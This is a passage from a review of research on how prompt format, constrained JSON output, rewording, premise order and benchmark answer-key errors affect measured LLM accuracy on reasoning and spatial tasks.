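*Format Sensitivity Index* measures missed answers directly. For each combination of model, task and prompt wrapper, it records accuracy and parseability, the share of replies from which the extraction rule gets any valid answer. For each model and task, the accuracy range (the prompt spread) is the highest accuracy across the wrappers minus the lowest, and the parseability range is the same difference in parseability.

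The study tested four models on seven non-synthetic tasks under five wrappers, with 200 questions and five runs of each. Across the 140 combinations, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. In a regression that controlled for the average effect of each model, task and wrapper, accuracy rose by 0.819 points for every point of parseability. Parseability explained 82% of the variance that remained after accounting for those effects.

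The 82% describes differences among the combinations, not the ranges. A rough check is to multiply each model's parseability range by 0.819 and compare the result with its accuracy range. All figures in the table are in points, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy range | Parseability range | 0.819 × parseability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 | 60.9 |
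| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Differences in how often answers can be parsed are enough to account for nearly the whole accuracy range of the three sensitive models. They account for almost none of Qwen's range, which is small.

Some of this link follows from the scoring rule, because the study counts every unparseable reply as wrong. For example, under the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with a code fence, the marks that open a block of code in a formatted document. The extraction rule could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. A rule that skipped the fence would probably have recovered many of the answers.

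The study also capped every reply at 24 tokens, even under the wrapper that asks for reasoning before the answer. That is barely enough to start reasoning. Low parseability therefore reflects both answers the parser missed and replies cut off before they reached an answer, and the data can't separate the two.

High parseability doesn't guarantee much either. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model can produce a wrong answer in perfectly valid JSON.

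### Does a required format make the reasoning worse?

JSON is a text format that puts each value in a named field, such as {"answer": "west"}. It makes answers easy to extract but may interfere with reasoning. Tam and colleagues compared free text, an instruction to use JSON, and JSON mode, a provider setting meant to produce valid JSON. In JSON mode, scores on Last Letter fell from 56.7% to 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 65.4% to 0.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

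Much of the change came from the order of the JSON fields. GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies all gave the answer before the reasoning. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it, so the JSON-mode test in effect measured answer-only replies.

Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, traced the same problem in Gemini to Google's software, which sorted the fields alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", improved the prompts, and got 81.3% on Last Letter with an enforced JSON format, against 82.7% in free text. A gap remained on Shuffled Objects, a synthetic task in which the model tracks items through a series of swaps, with scores of 86.2% in the enforced format and 97.2% in free text.

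Kurt, who works for a company that sells software for structured output, objected to the prompts. One of the JSON-mode prompts told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming a tool. With the same clear prompt in both conditions, the model scored 77% on Last Letter when the software enforced JSON and 73% when it didn't. The test has only 150 questions, so the difference is about six questions.

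These criticisms don't explain all of the 2024 results. When Tam and colleagues merely instructed Llama 3 8B to use JSON, its score on Last Letter fell from 70.1% to 28.0%. Only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse, so its answers really were worse. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K also fell, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but most of that loss was a marking problem, because about 60% of its replies failed to parse.

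Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Constrained decoding can enforce a format by blocking every next token that would break the rules. They tested ten models with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on tasks that included ZebraLogic, a synthetic set of logic puzzles. On MATH-500, extraction rules kept missing correct answers inside the markup, and the measured loss shrank when they used a model judge instead.

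Across the six open models, accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. Formatted replies were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, which suggests that the format disrupts the written reasoning. When the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

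The loss varies widely between models. On ZebraLogic, requesting JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 8.3 points but raised GPT-5.4 nano's by 13.5. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of the questions on which GPT-5.4 nano did better with a format and found that its mistakes in free text were mostly genuine reasoning errors. The format seems to have helped it work through the clues in order. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also lost little or nothing on average from a format request. Requiring JSON from every model may therefore put some open models at a disadvantage.

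Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also blame the prompt, and they prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Keep the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and let y be the correct answer. At each token of y, the software removes the forbidden tokens and rescales the rest. This gives

P(y with constraint) = P(y without constraint) / Z

where Z is the product, over the tokens of y, of the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall, provided the constraint allows that answer.

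Suppose the correct answer is "west", and the model starts its answer with "west" with probability 0.6, "east" with 0.1 and "The" with 0.3. A constraint that allows only directions removes "The", which leaves a total probability Z of 0.7 and raises the probability of "west" to 0.86. However, "The" might have been the start of "The lake is to the west". If it always was, a marker that accepts full sentences would have given credit 90% of the time without any constraint. The proof counts an answer as wrong if the software can't extract it, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer answers.

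The guarantee also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested six Qwen models on Last Letter, and four did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer. The JSON requirement also made Qwen3.5-9B far more sensitive to prompt wording. It averaged 77% inside JSON, with a standard deviation of 27 points across wordings, compared with 86.8% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points when it reasoned freely.

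*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse of Lee and colleagues' main finding. Across the three models it covers, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 3.4-point loss in accuracy to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The conflict comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. They also found one large loss from enforcement. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on MATH-500 when the software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of a solution. Enforcement usually lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can cause large losses for particular combinations of model and format.

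### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The answer to a spatial question is a word or two, so only the reasoning before it can use up the available space. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the answer is a list of moves, which can itself be too long to fit. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

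*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other synthetic puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi prompt asked for the complete list of moves, with each move written as three numbers, so [1, 0, 2] meant moving disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. It also asked for a complete list whenever the model explored a possible solution in its reasoning. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. The researchers excluded replies that ignored the requested format, so answers missed because of their format are unlikely to explain the results.

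Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit on how far they can scale up their reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured output length. Lawsen's first version assumed that the models wrote out the full list at every step of their reasoning. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this. The corrected version counts about 10 tokens per move for a single list:

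tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

Writing out the solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the token limit, but thirteen disks take about 82,000, which exceeds it. Eight disks take only about 2,600. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, but argued that the models were cutting their answers short. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

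Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the full list of 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, a famous textbook algorithm, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

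Lawsen's other objection was correct. In a second puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a boat that holds three. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs, but the study still counted every failure against the models.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten disks. At 10 tokens per move, a list reaches move 40 after about 400 tokens, so neither the token limit nor stopping early can explain the mistake.

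In other tests, models also failed without running out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No reply reached the limit, so the paper rules it out as the main cause of failure. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, continued for another 40 steps, and then wrote that every disk was in place.

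Longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that alone doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores. Its error rate per move must also rise as the puzzle grows. Lawsen notes that if each token is right with probability p, then all T tokens are right with probability p^T, and the same formula works for moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 77% with eight and 36% with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but did far worse than this on the larger puzzles.

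The exchange showed that some of the original puzzles were impossible to solve or too long to write out, but that neither fault caused the collapse at around eight disks. The two sides still disagree about what the collapse means. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out a long procedure without error as part of reasoning, so they think writing a program that generates the moves avoids what they wanted to measure. Lawsen thinks a model that can write the program has solved the puzzle, and that listing the moves takes no further reasoning.

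## What happens when the same logic or arithmetic problem is reworded?

Changing the names in a problem usually moves a model's score by only a few points. Changing the numbers has lowered some small models' scores by 6 to 12 points, and reordering the sentences or adding an irrelevant one has lowered some 2024 models' scores by more than 30. But these changes can make the problem harder, so not all of the loss comes from sensitivity to wording. Newer models mostly handle reordering and irrelevant sentences better, although GPT-5 lost about 11 points when researchers rephrased the premises of a simple ordering problem.

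This section covers changes to the problem itself that either keep the answer the same or let it be reached by the same steps. The changes covered so far altered only the text around the question.

### Which changes keep the difficulty the same?

The table illustrates the arithmetic changes with the problem "Ana has 12 coins and finds 7 more. How many does she have?" It illustrates the other changes with short logic problems.

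| Change | Example | Correct answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Ana becomes Kenji | Same | Practically the same |
| Numbers | 12 and 7 become 468 and 357 | New, by the same steps | Higher, because of the extra digits and carrying |
| Order of premises | The last rule of a deduction comes first | Same | Higher if the solver has to look back |
| Wording of a premise | "A is in front of B" becomes "B is behind A" | Same | Slightly higher if the solver has to convert it back |
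| Irrelevant sentence | "Two of the coins are old" | Same, if the sentence really is irrelevant | Higher, because the solver has to decide to ignore it |
| Wording of the question | "Is it true that" becomes "Is it false that" | Reversed | Higher, because of the negation |

Only changing the names comes close to testing wording alone. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) counts both paraphrases and padding as meaning-preserving because the right answer stays the same. That definition is reasonable, but padding can still make a problem harder.

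Some tests change a familiar problem so that its correct answer changes too, whereas rewording should leave a model's answer the same. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 such variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models it tested solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because it gave the well-known solution to the original puzzle.

### GSM-Symbolic and its 50 versions of each question

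In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's school arithmetic questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each a range of values, and added conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. The researchers read ten versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

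They tested 25 models with eight demonstrations and chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the standard deviation expected by chance if the model answered 100 independent questions at its average accuracy.

| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | Average over 50 new sets (%) | Standard deviation across sets (points) | Expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
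| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Gemma 2 9B's score differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of new questions, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing only the names moved scores less than changing the numbers. For most of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range for the new sets, which could mean that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

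### Do the spread and the drop mean what they seem to?

The spread is less surprising than it looks. If a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, its score on n independent questions has a standard deviation of

100 × √(p(1 − p) / n) points

With an accuracy of 82.1% and 100 questions per set, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than Phi-3.5-mini's 3.4. The best and worst of 50 sets typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 3.4 points would produce a range of about 15 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, made this objection and concluded that the variation was to be expected.

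Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this is the wrong model of a reasoner. They argued that whether someone answers a question correctly should depend only on whether they understand it, whatever names it uses. The probability of a correct answer would then be 1 or 0 for each question, and the score would not vary between sets.

The data fall between these two positions. If pₜ is the probability of success on template t, the variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over the 100 templates. For Gemma 2 9B, that sum is about 9. No template can contribute more than 0.25, so the model must have answered roughly 36 or more of the templates correctly with some fillings and incorrectly with others. Its answers did depend on the details, as Mirzadeh and colleagues argued. But those details included the numbers, so some errors may reflect harder arithmetic rather than a failure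 to understand the question.

When Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the original score with the scores on the 50 new sets, they treated the original as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, however, the original 88% comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The average of the new scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and counting only that error makes the 5.9-point drop look very large. With both errors included, the drop is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

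ICLR Blogposts used a test that allows for both errors and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did better. Two of these four results are doubtful because some of the figures were probably copied into the wrong row. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new sets as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points. There was weak evidence of an overall decline across seven models from different families.

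The new numbers were also larger. In the one template that the paper prints in full, the original question has 62 toys, and the new versions have between 100 and 500. The blog post used Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at plain addition to estimate that the model would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's actual drop, but it comes from a single template. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked Gemma 2 9B's equations and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Arithmetic therefore seems to explain less of Gemma's drop, unless its solutions needed many equations.

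Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that takes both the shared templates and the larger numbers into account:

log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b × variant + c × number size

Here aₜ is how easy template t is for the model, and "variant" is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original. Number size is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so it grows with the number of digits. If b is negative, the model does worse on generated questions than on original ones from the same template.

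Without the term for number size, b was significant for 8 of the 20 models. With the term, it remained significant for only four of those eight. The results also depended on the prompt template. For five of the original eight, the difference was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts, two of which asked for a Python function instead of a written solution.

A non-significant result does not rule out an effect, especially with only 100 original questions. But the claim that models in general do worse when names and numbers change is much weaker than it first appeared, and GPT-4o's score hardly dropped even in the original data.

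### What does an irrelevant clause do?

Scores dropped much more when *GSM-Symbolic* added an irrelevant clause to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. These drops are too large to be chance, and critics writing in ICLR Blogposts also found them significant for every model.

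Some of the clauses may not really be irrelevant. The kiwi clause clearly is irrelevant, but another question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, because the word "if" makes the donation sound like part of the calculation.

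*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so the study used Opus to write a new clause for each of 945 questions. Across all 945, the original drop reappeared. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

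This is good evidence that ambiguity causes much of the drop, but the filtering could exaggerate the improvement. The judge is also a language model, so it may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models, including some that a person would ignore. A second judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two agreed only modestly on which to keep. With the second judge's selection, the drop was also indistinguishable from zero, but with 117 questions the test could miss a drop of a few points.

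### Does the order of the premises matter?

Suppose a logic problem states that Rex is a wumpus, every wumpus is a gorp, and every gorp is blue. In this order, a solver can use each fact as soon as it appears. If the last fact comes first, the solver has to remember the rule about gorps until it learns that Rex is one.

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models did best when the premises followed the order of the proof. When a problem required reading back and forth, performance fell by more than 30%. Order also affected performance on arithmetic problems. People also prefer premises in a helpful order, but the order affects them much less. The paper does not settle on an explanation, but suggests that the cause may be left-to-right text generation, the training objective, or the mix of training data.

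Later studies found smaller effects and don't all agree. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) generated problems about which object stands in front of which. Shuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The two studies use different kinds of problem, so comparing them does not show how much newer models have improved. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling lowered the score of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relations and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles.

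Reordering the premises can also help. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing them significantly reduced logical fallacies in most models. People show similar order effects. The original order may make a wrong conclusion tempting, and a different order may make that conclusion less obvious.

The most important result for comparing models is that shuffling a puzzle's statements can erase one model's lead over another. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tests models on puzzles built from several people's statements. It scores them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which on the scale used here is 100 for perfect answers and around 0 for guessing. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by 8.1 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16.5, turning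 Claude's lead of about 25 points into a 0.1-point lead for GPT-4o. The paper attributes part of GPT-4o's gain to the puzzles having more "no" answers than "yes" answers, so the gain does not simply reflect better reasoning.

### Rephrasing the premises or the question

On the ordering problems in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 scored 9.1 points lower when the premises were fully rewritten than when they were only shuffled, and GPT-5 scored 11.2 points lower. The rewriting included turning relations round, as in "B is behind A", which adds a small conversion step but leaves the facts and the answer unchanged.

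As with reworded instructions, changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average. When the researchers added distracting information, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.2 points even though 29.4% of answers changed between right and wrong. Random variation between runs would produce a similar balance of gains and losses, so the 29.4% has to be compared with the share that changes when the model answers the same problem again.

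In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) varied the question instead. Their program generated 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". In a typical prompt, the premise is "Savir must be at the party" and the question is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. They tested 29 models, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level where possible.

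Superficial changes had little effect on accuracy. Across five versions with different activities, such as a party or a meeting, a model's best and worst accuracy differed by 3.4 points on average. For 23 of the models, replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven nationality groups changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points. Average accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 71.4% across five ways of asking the question without a negation, such as "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that".

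Negation had a far larger effect. When the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1%. With "not correct" or "not valid", their scores fell to 17.5% and 20.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the models were usually giving the opposite of the expected answer rather than guessing.

The reason is probably the English wording. "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" can be a question about whether the claim is incorrect, but it more often invites the listener to agree that Savir might come. That second reading reverses the right answers and raises Sonnet's score to 82.5% and Opus's to 79.2%, slightly better than with "incorrect" and "invalid". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. Ambiguous question wording can make a generated answer key wrong, as can faulty sentence patterns like StepGame's.

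### Requiring every variant to be right

Consistency on its own is a poor measure of ability. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent across names, orders and paraphrases. Qwen3 0.6B came close to doing this in Hasan and colleagues' data. On questions without a negation, it got 99.7% right when the inference was valid and the answer was "yes", but only 3.0% when it was invalid and the answer was "no". A better measure gives credit only when the model gets every version right.

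*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with questions that people find easy. The researchers wrote the seed questions themselves, so the benchmark is not synthetic in the sense used here. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has three variations that change the wording, objects or layout of the original.

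The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they got credit for a problem only if they answered all four of its variants correctly on repeated attempts. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest model in Kelly and colleagues' chart scored 18.6%.

As with Thakur and colleagues' count of problems solved under every wording, part of this fall comes from requiring several answers to all be correct. If a model had an independent 0.97 probability of getting each answer right, it would get eight in a row right 78% of the time. Two attempts at each of four variants already make eight answers, so the leading models did better than this calculation predicts. Their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families, where they fail repeatedly, while they get most of the others right every time.

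The 85.8% also doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from wording. A model could fail a family because a new variant confuses it, or because it sometimes gets the same question wrong on a second attempt. Separating the two would require comparing repeated answers to one variant with answers to different variants.

The figure also doesn't describe easy questions in general, because every seed question had caused at least one error in four attempts by at least one of five earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include an image and that visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. The leading models are therefore probably more reliable on text-only problems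 than the overall figure suggests.

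## What happens when the same spatial problem is reworded?

Renaming the objects in a spatial story hardly changes a model's score. The large drops, some of more than 50 points, come from changes that also require more reasoning, and from sentences that are ambiguous or wrong. Nearly all the tests below use synthetic questions. The newest model tested is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the results may understate how well current models perform.

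### When the story contradicts the answer key

As Li and colleagues found, 14 of StepGame's 214 crowd-written sentence patterns don't match the direction they are filed under. One of them is filed under "right", so the program uses it to put the first object to the right of the second. With A as the first object and B as the second, it produces this sentence:

> B and A are parallel, and B is to the right of A.

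The answer key has A on the right, but the sentence puts A on the left. A model that reads the sentence correctly will answer "left", and the evaluator will mark it wrong.

Four of the patterns cannot be fixed. One compares an object with itself, and another always mentions an "Object A", whatever the second object is called. The other two each appear under several directions, so a reader cannot tell from a finished story which direction the program used. Li and colleagues' corrected version of the benchmark omits sentences from these four patterns.

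In stories without irrelevant sentences, faulty patterns affected 7.64% of the questions at k = 1 and 54.29% at k = 10. The share grows because a longer story uses more patterns, and a single faulty one is enough to affect it. If each sentence has an independent probability f of being faulty, then

share of stories affected = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.0764, this gives 32.8% at k = 5 and 54.8% at k = 10, close to the actual 32.54% and 54.29%. Irrelevant sentences add more chances for a fault. In the version of StepGame that includes them, the share rises from 20.43% to 74.21%.

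However, the answer key can still be right for an affected question. Reversing one "right" moves an object two columns to the left. If the object should be three columns to the right of the other, it ends up one column to the right, so the direction stays the same. Some StepGame questions can also be answered without the faulty sentence.

Results from an earlier system by Yang, Ishay and Lee suggest roughly how many answer keys were wrong. The system used GPT-3 to translate each sentence into a formal relation and a logic program to do the reasoning. On the original StepGame, it scored 92.6% at one hop, almost exactly the share of stories without a faulty pattern, and 88.3% at ten hops. So probably no more than about one in eight of the ten-hop answer keys was wrong. When Li and colleagues ran the same method on their corrected version, it got 998 of 1,000 questions right.

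Because of these faults, even a model that reads and reasons perfectly would score only about 90%. This hardly matters for a model that scores 30%, but it makes two very good models look more alike than they are.

Li and colleagues also tested how well older models understood single sentences. Of 200 sentences, text-davinci-003 misread two, GPT-3.5 Turbo misread eight, and the much smaller text-curie-001 misread 119. The varied wording of StepGame's sentences was evidently not the main difficulty for the larger models.

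### A traveller, a lake and a road

In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) tested 28 models on short scenes with no chain of relations. The questions come from their 2024 paper of the same title. A program generates them from six patterns, shown here for a traveller on the east side of something.

| Pattern | Scene and question | Correct answer |
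|---|---|---|
| Lake | The traveller follows the shore of a lake. Where is the lake? | West |
| Lake, turning back | The same, but the traveller turns round and heads back. | West |
| Park | The traveller follows the side of a park. Where is the bandstand at its centre? | West |
| Road | The traveller follows one side of a road that runs north to south. Where is the road? | West |
| Island | The traveller follows the shore of an island. Where is the sea? | East |
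| Island, turning back | The same, but the traveller turns round and heads back. | East |

The program combines each of six patterns with 16 pairs of directions (eight sides, with two directions of travel for each). It also uses ten ways of travelling, from walking to unicycling, and six grammatical persons (I, we, you, he, she and they). That makes 6 × 16 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 questions. The way of travelling and the person do not affect the answer.

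Every model got a system message that listed the eight allowed directions and ended "Please only reply with the answer. No yapping." A reasoning model can still reason before it replies, but an ordinary model that obeys has to answer immediately. DeepSeek's reasoning model did far better than the ordinary model it was trained from, and the instruction may account for some of the gap. Cohn and Blackwell now advise against "No yapping" for this reason.

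The best model, o1, scored 0.92 overall but only 0.55 on the road pattern, which implies about 0.99 on the other five. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, for an overall score of 0.83. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 0.41 on the road pattern.

The o1 model leads GPT-4.5 by 9 points, but it would fall very slightly behind if the road pattern were excluded.

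### Did the models misread the road question?

"In which direction is the road?" can mean "Where is the road from here?" or "Which way does the road run?" Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that the wording could be improved, and suggest adding "from" and a mention of the traveller. But they doubt that the wording alone explains the low scores.

Misreading the question probably explains nearly all of GPT-4.5's errors on the road questions. In 91% of its answers, the model was 90 degrees off, naming a direction along the road. In the rest, it gave the road's course, such as "north-south". Random guessing would get one question in eight right, so a score of zero on 960 questions suggests that the model was consistently answering a different question. Claude's models did much the same when Hasan and colleagues asked them whether a claim was "not correct".

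The 2024 results support the same conclusion. The eight models gave 1,762 replies that weren't on the list of allowed answers. Of these, 1,595 were to road questions, and they too described the road's course. Road questions also made up 368 of the 628 questions that none of the eight models got right. Rerunning the 960 road questions with "from you" added would show how much of the problem comes from ambiguity and how much from reasoning.

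Cohn and Blackwell also find GPT-4.5's all-or-nothing results suspicious and wonder whether the model had trained on their benchmark. That could explain its perfect score on the other 4,800 questions, but a model that had learned the answers should also have got the road questions right. The perfect score is also less surprising given that o1 was nearly perfect on the same 4,800 questions. New scenes, such as a walk round a castle wall, would test for prior training better than more questions from the same six patterns.

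The irrelevant details had modest effects. In the 2024 study, the way of travelling made little difference. In the 2025 study, the best four models ranked in the same order for all ten ways of travelling, while some weaker models varied more. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking and worst with unicycling, racing and driving. It was also less accurate with "she" than with "he".

Changing the direction mattered more for some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.825 when the answer was south-east and 0.614 when it was north, although rotating the whole scene doesn't change the reasoning required. Each direction has 720 questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap close to that size. Most models, including Claude on average, did worse on diagonals than on the four main directions, which makes Claude's score for north harder to explain.

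### Changing one feature of a story at a time

Cohn and Blackwell's scenes need very little reasoning. McPheat and colleagues used DecompSR to test rewording on questions with many hops, changing one feature at a time. They used five demonstrations, with 200 questions for each hop count.

One rewording of the stories changed only the objects' names, replacing codes such as XJT with male or female first names, British cities or invented words. GPT-4o and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored about the same with all of them.

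The other changes give the model something extra to do. In the table, each pair of figures shows accuracy before and after the change.

| Change | Extra work | GPT-4o, 1 hop | GPT-4o, 10 hops | o4-mini, 1 hop | o4-mini, 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | Read another language | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
| English to Swedish | Read another language | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.07 |
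| Invented direction words | Work out what eight words mean | 0.99 → 0.37 | 0.21 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.26 |
| Shuffled sentences | Search for the next link | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.65 |
| Irrelevant sentences | Decide what to ignore | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.73 |

GPT-4o's ten-hop scores are of little use for measuring the effect of wording, because the model starts so close to the guess rate of 0.125 that its score can hardly fall. A researcher who looked only at that column could mistake GPT-4o's inability to solve ten-hop questions for robustness to every change in the table.

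In a shuffled story, the solver has to search the unused sentences for each link. A person doing this by hand would read ten sentences for an ordered ten-hop story and about 33, on average, for a shuffled one. With 50 hops, the figures are 50 and about 660. A language model doesn't search in quite this way, but o4-mini's scores fit the pattern. Shuffling lowered its accuracy by 15 points at ten hops and by 53 points, from 0.69 to 0.16, at 50 hops.

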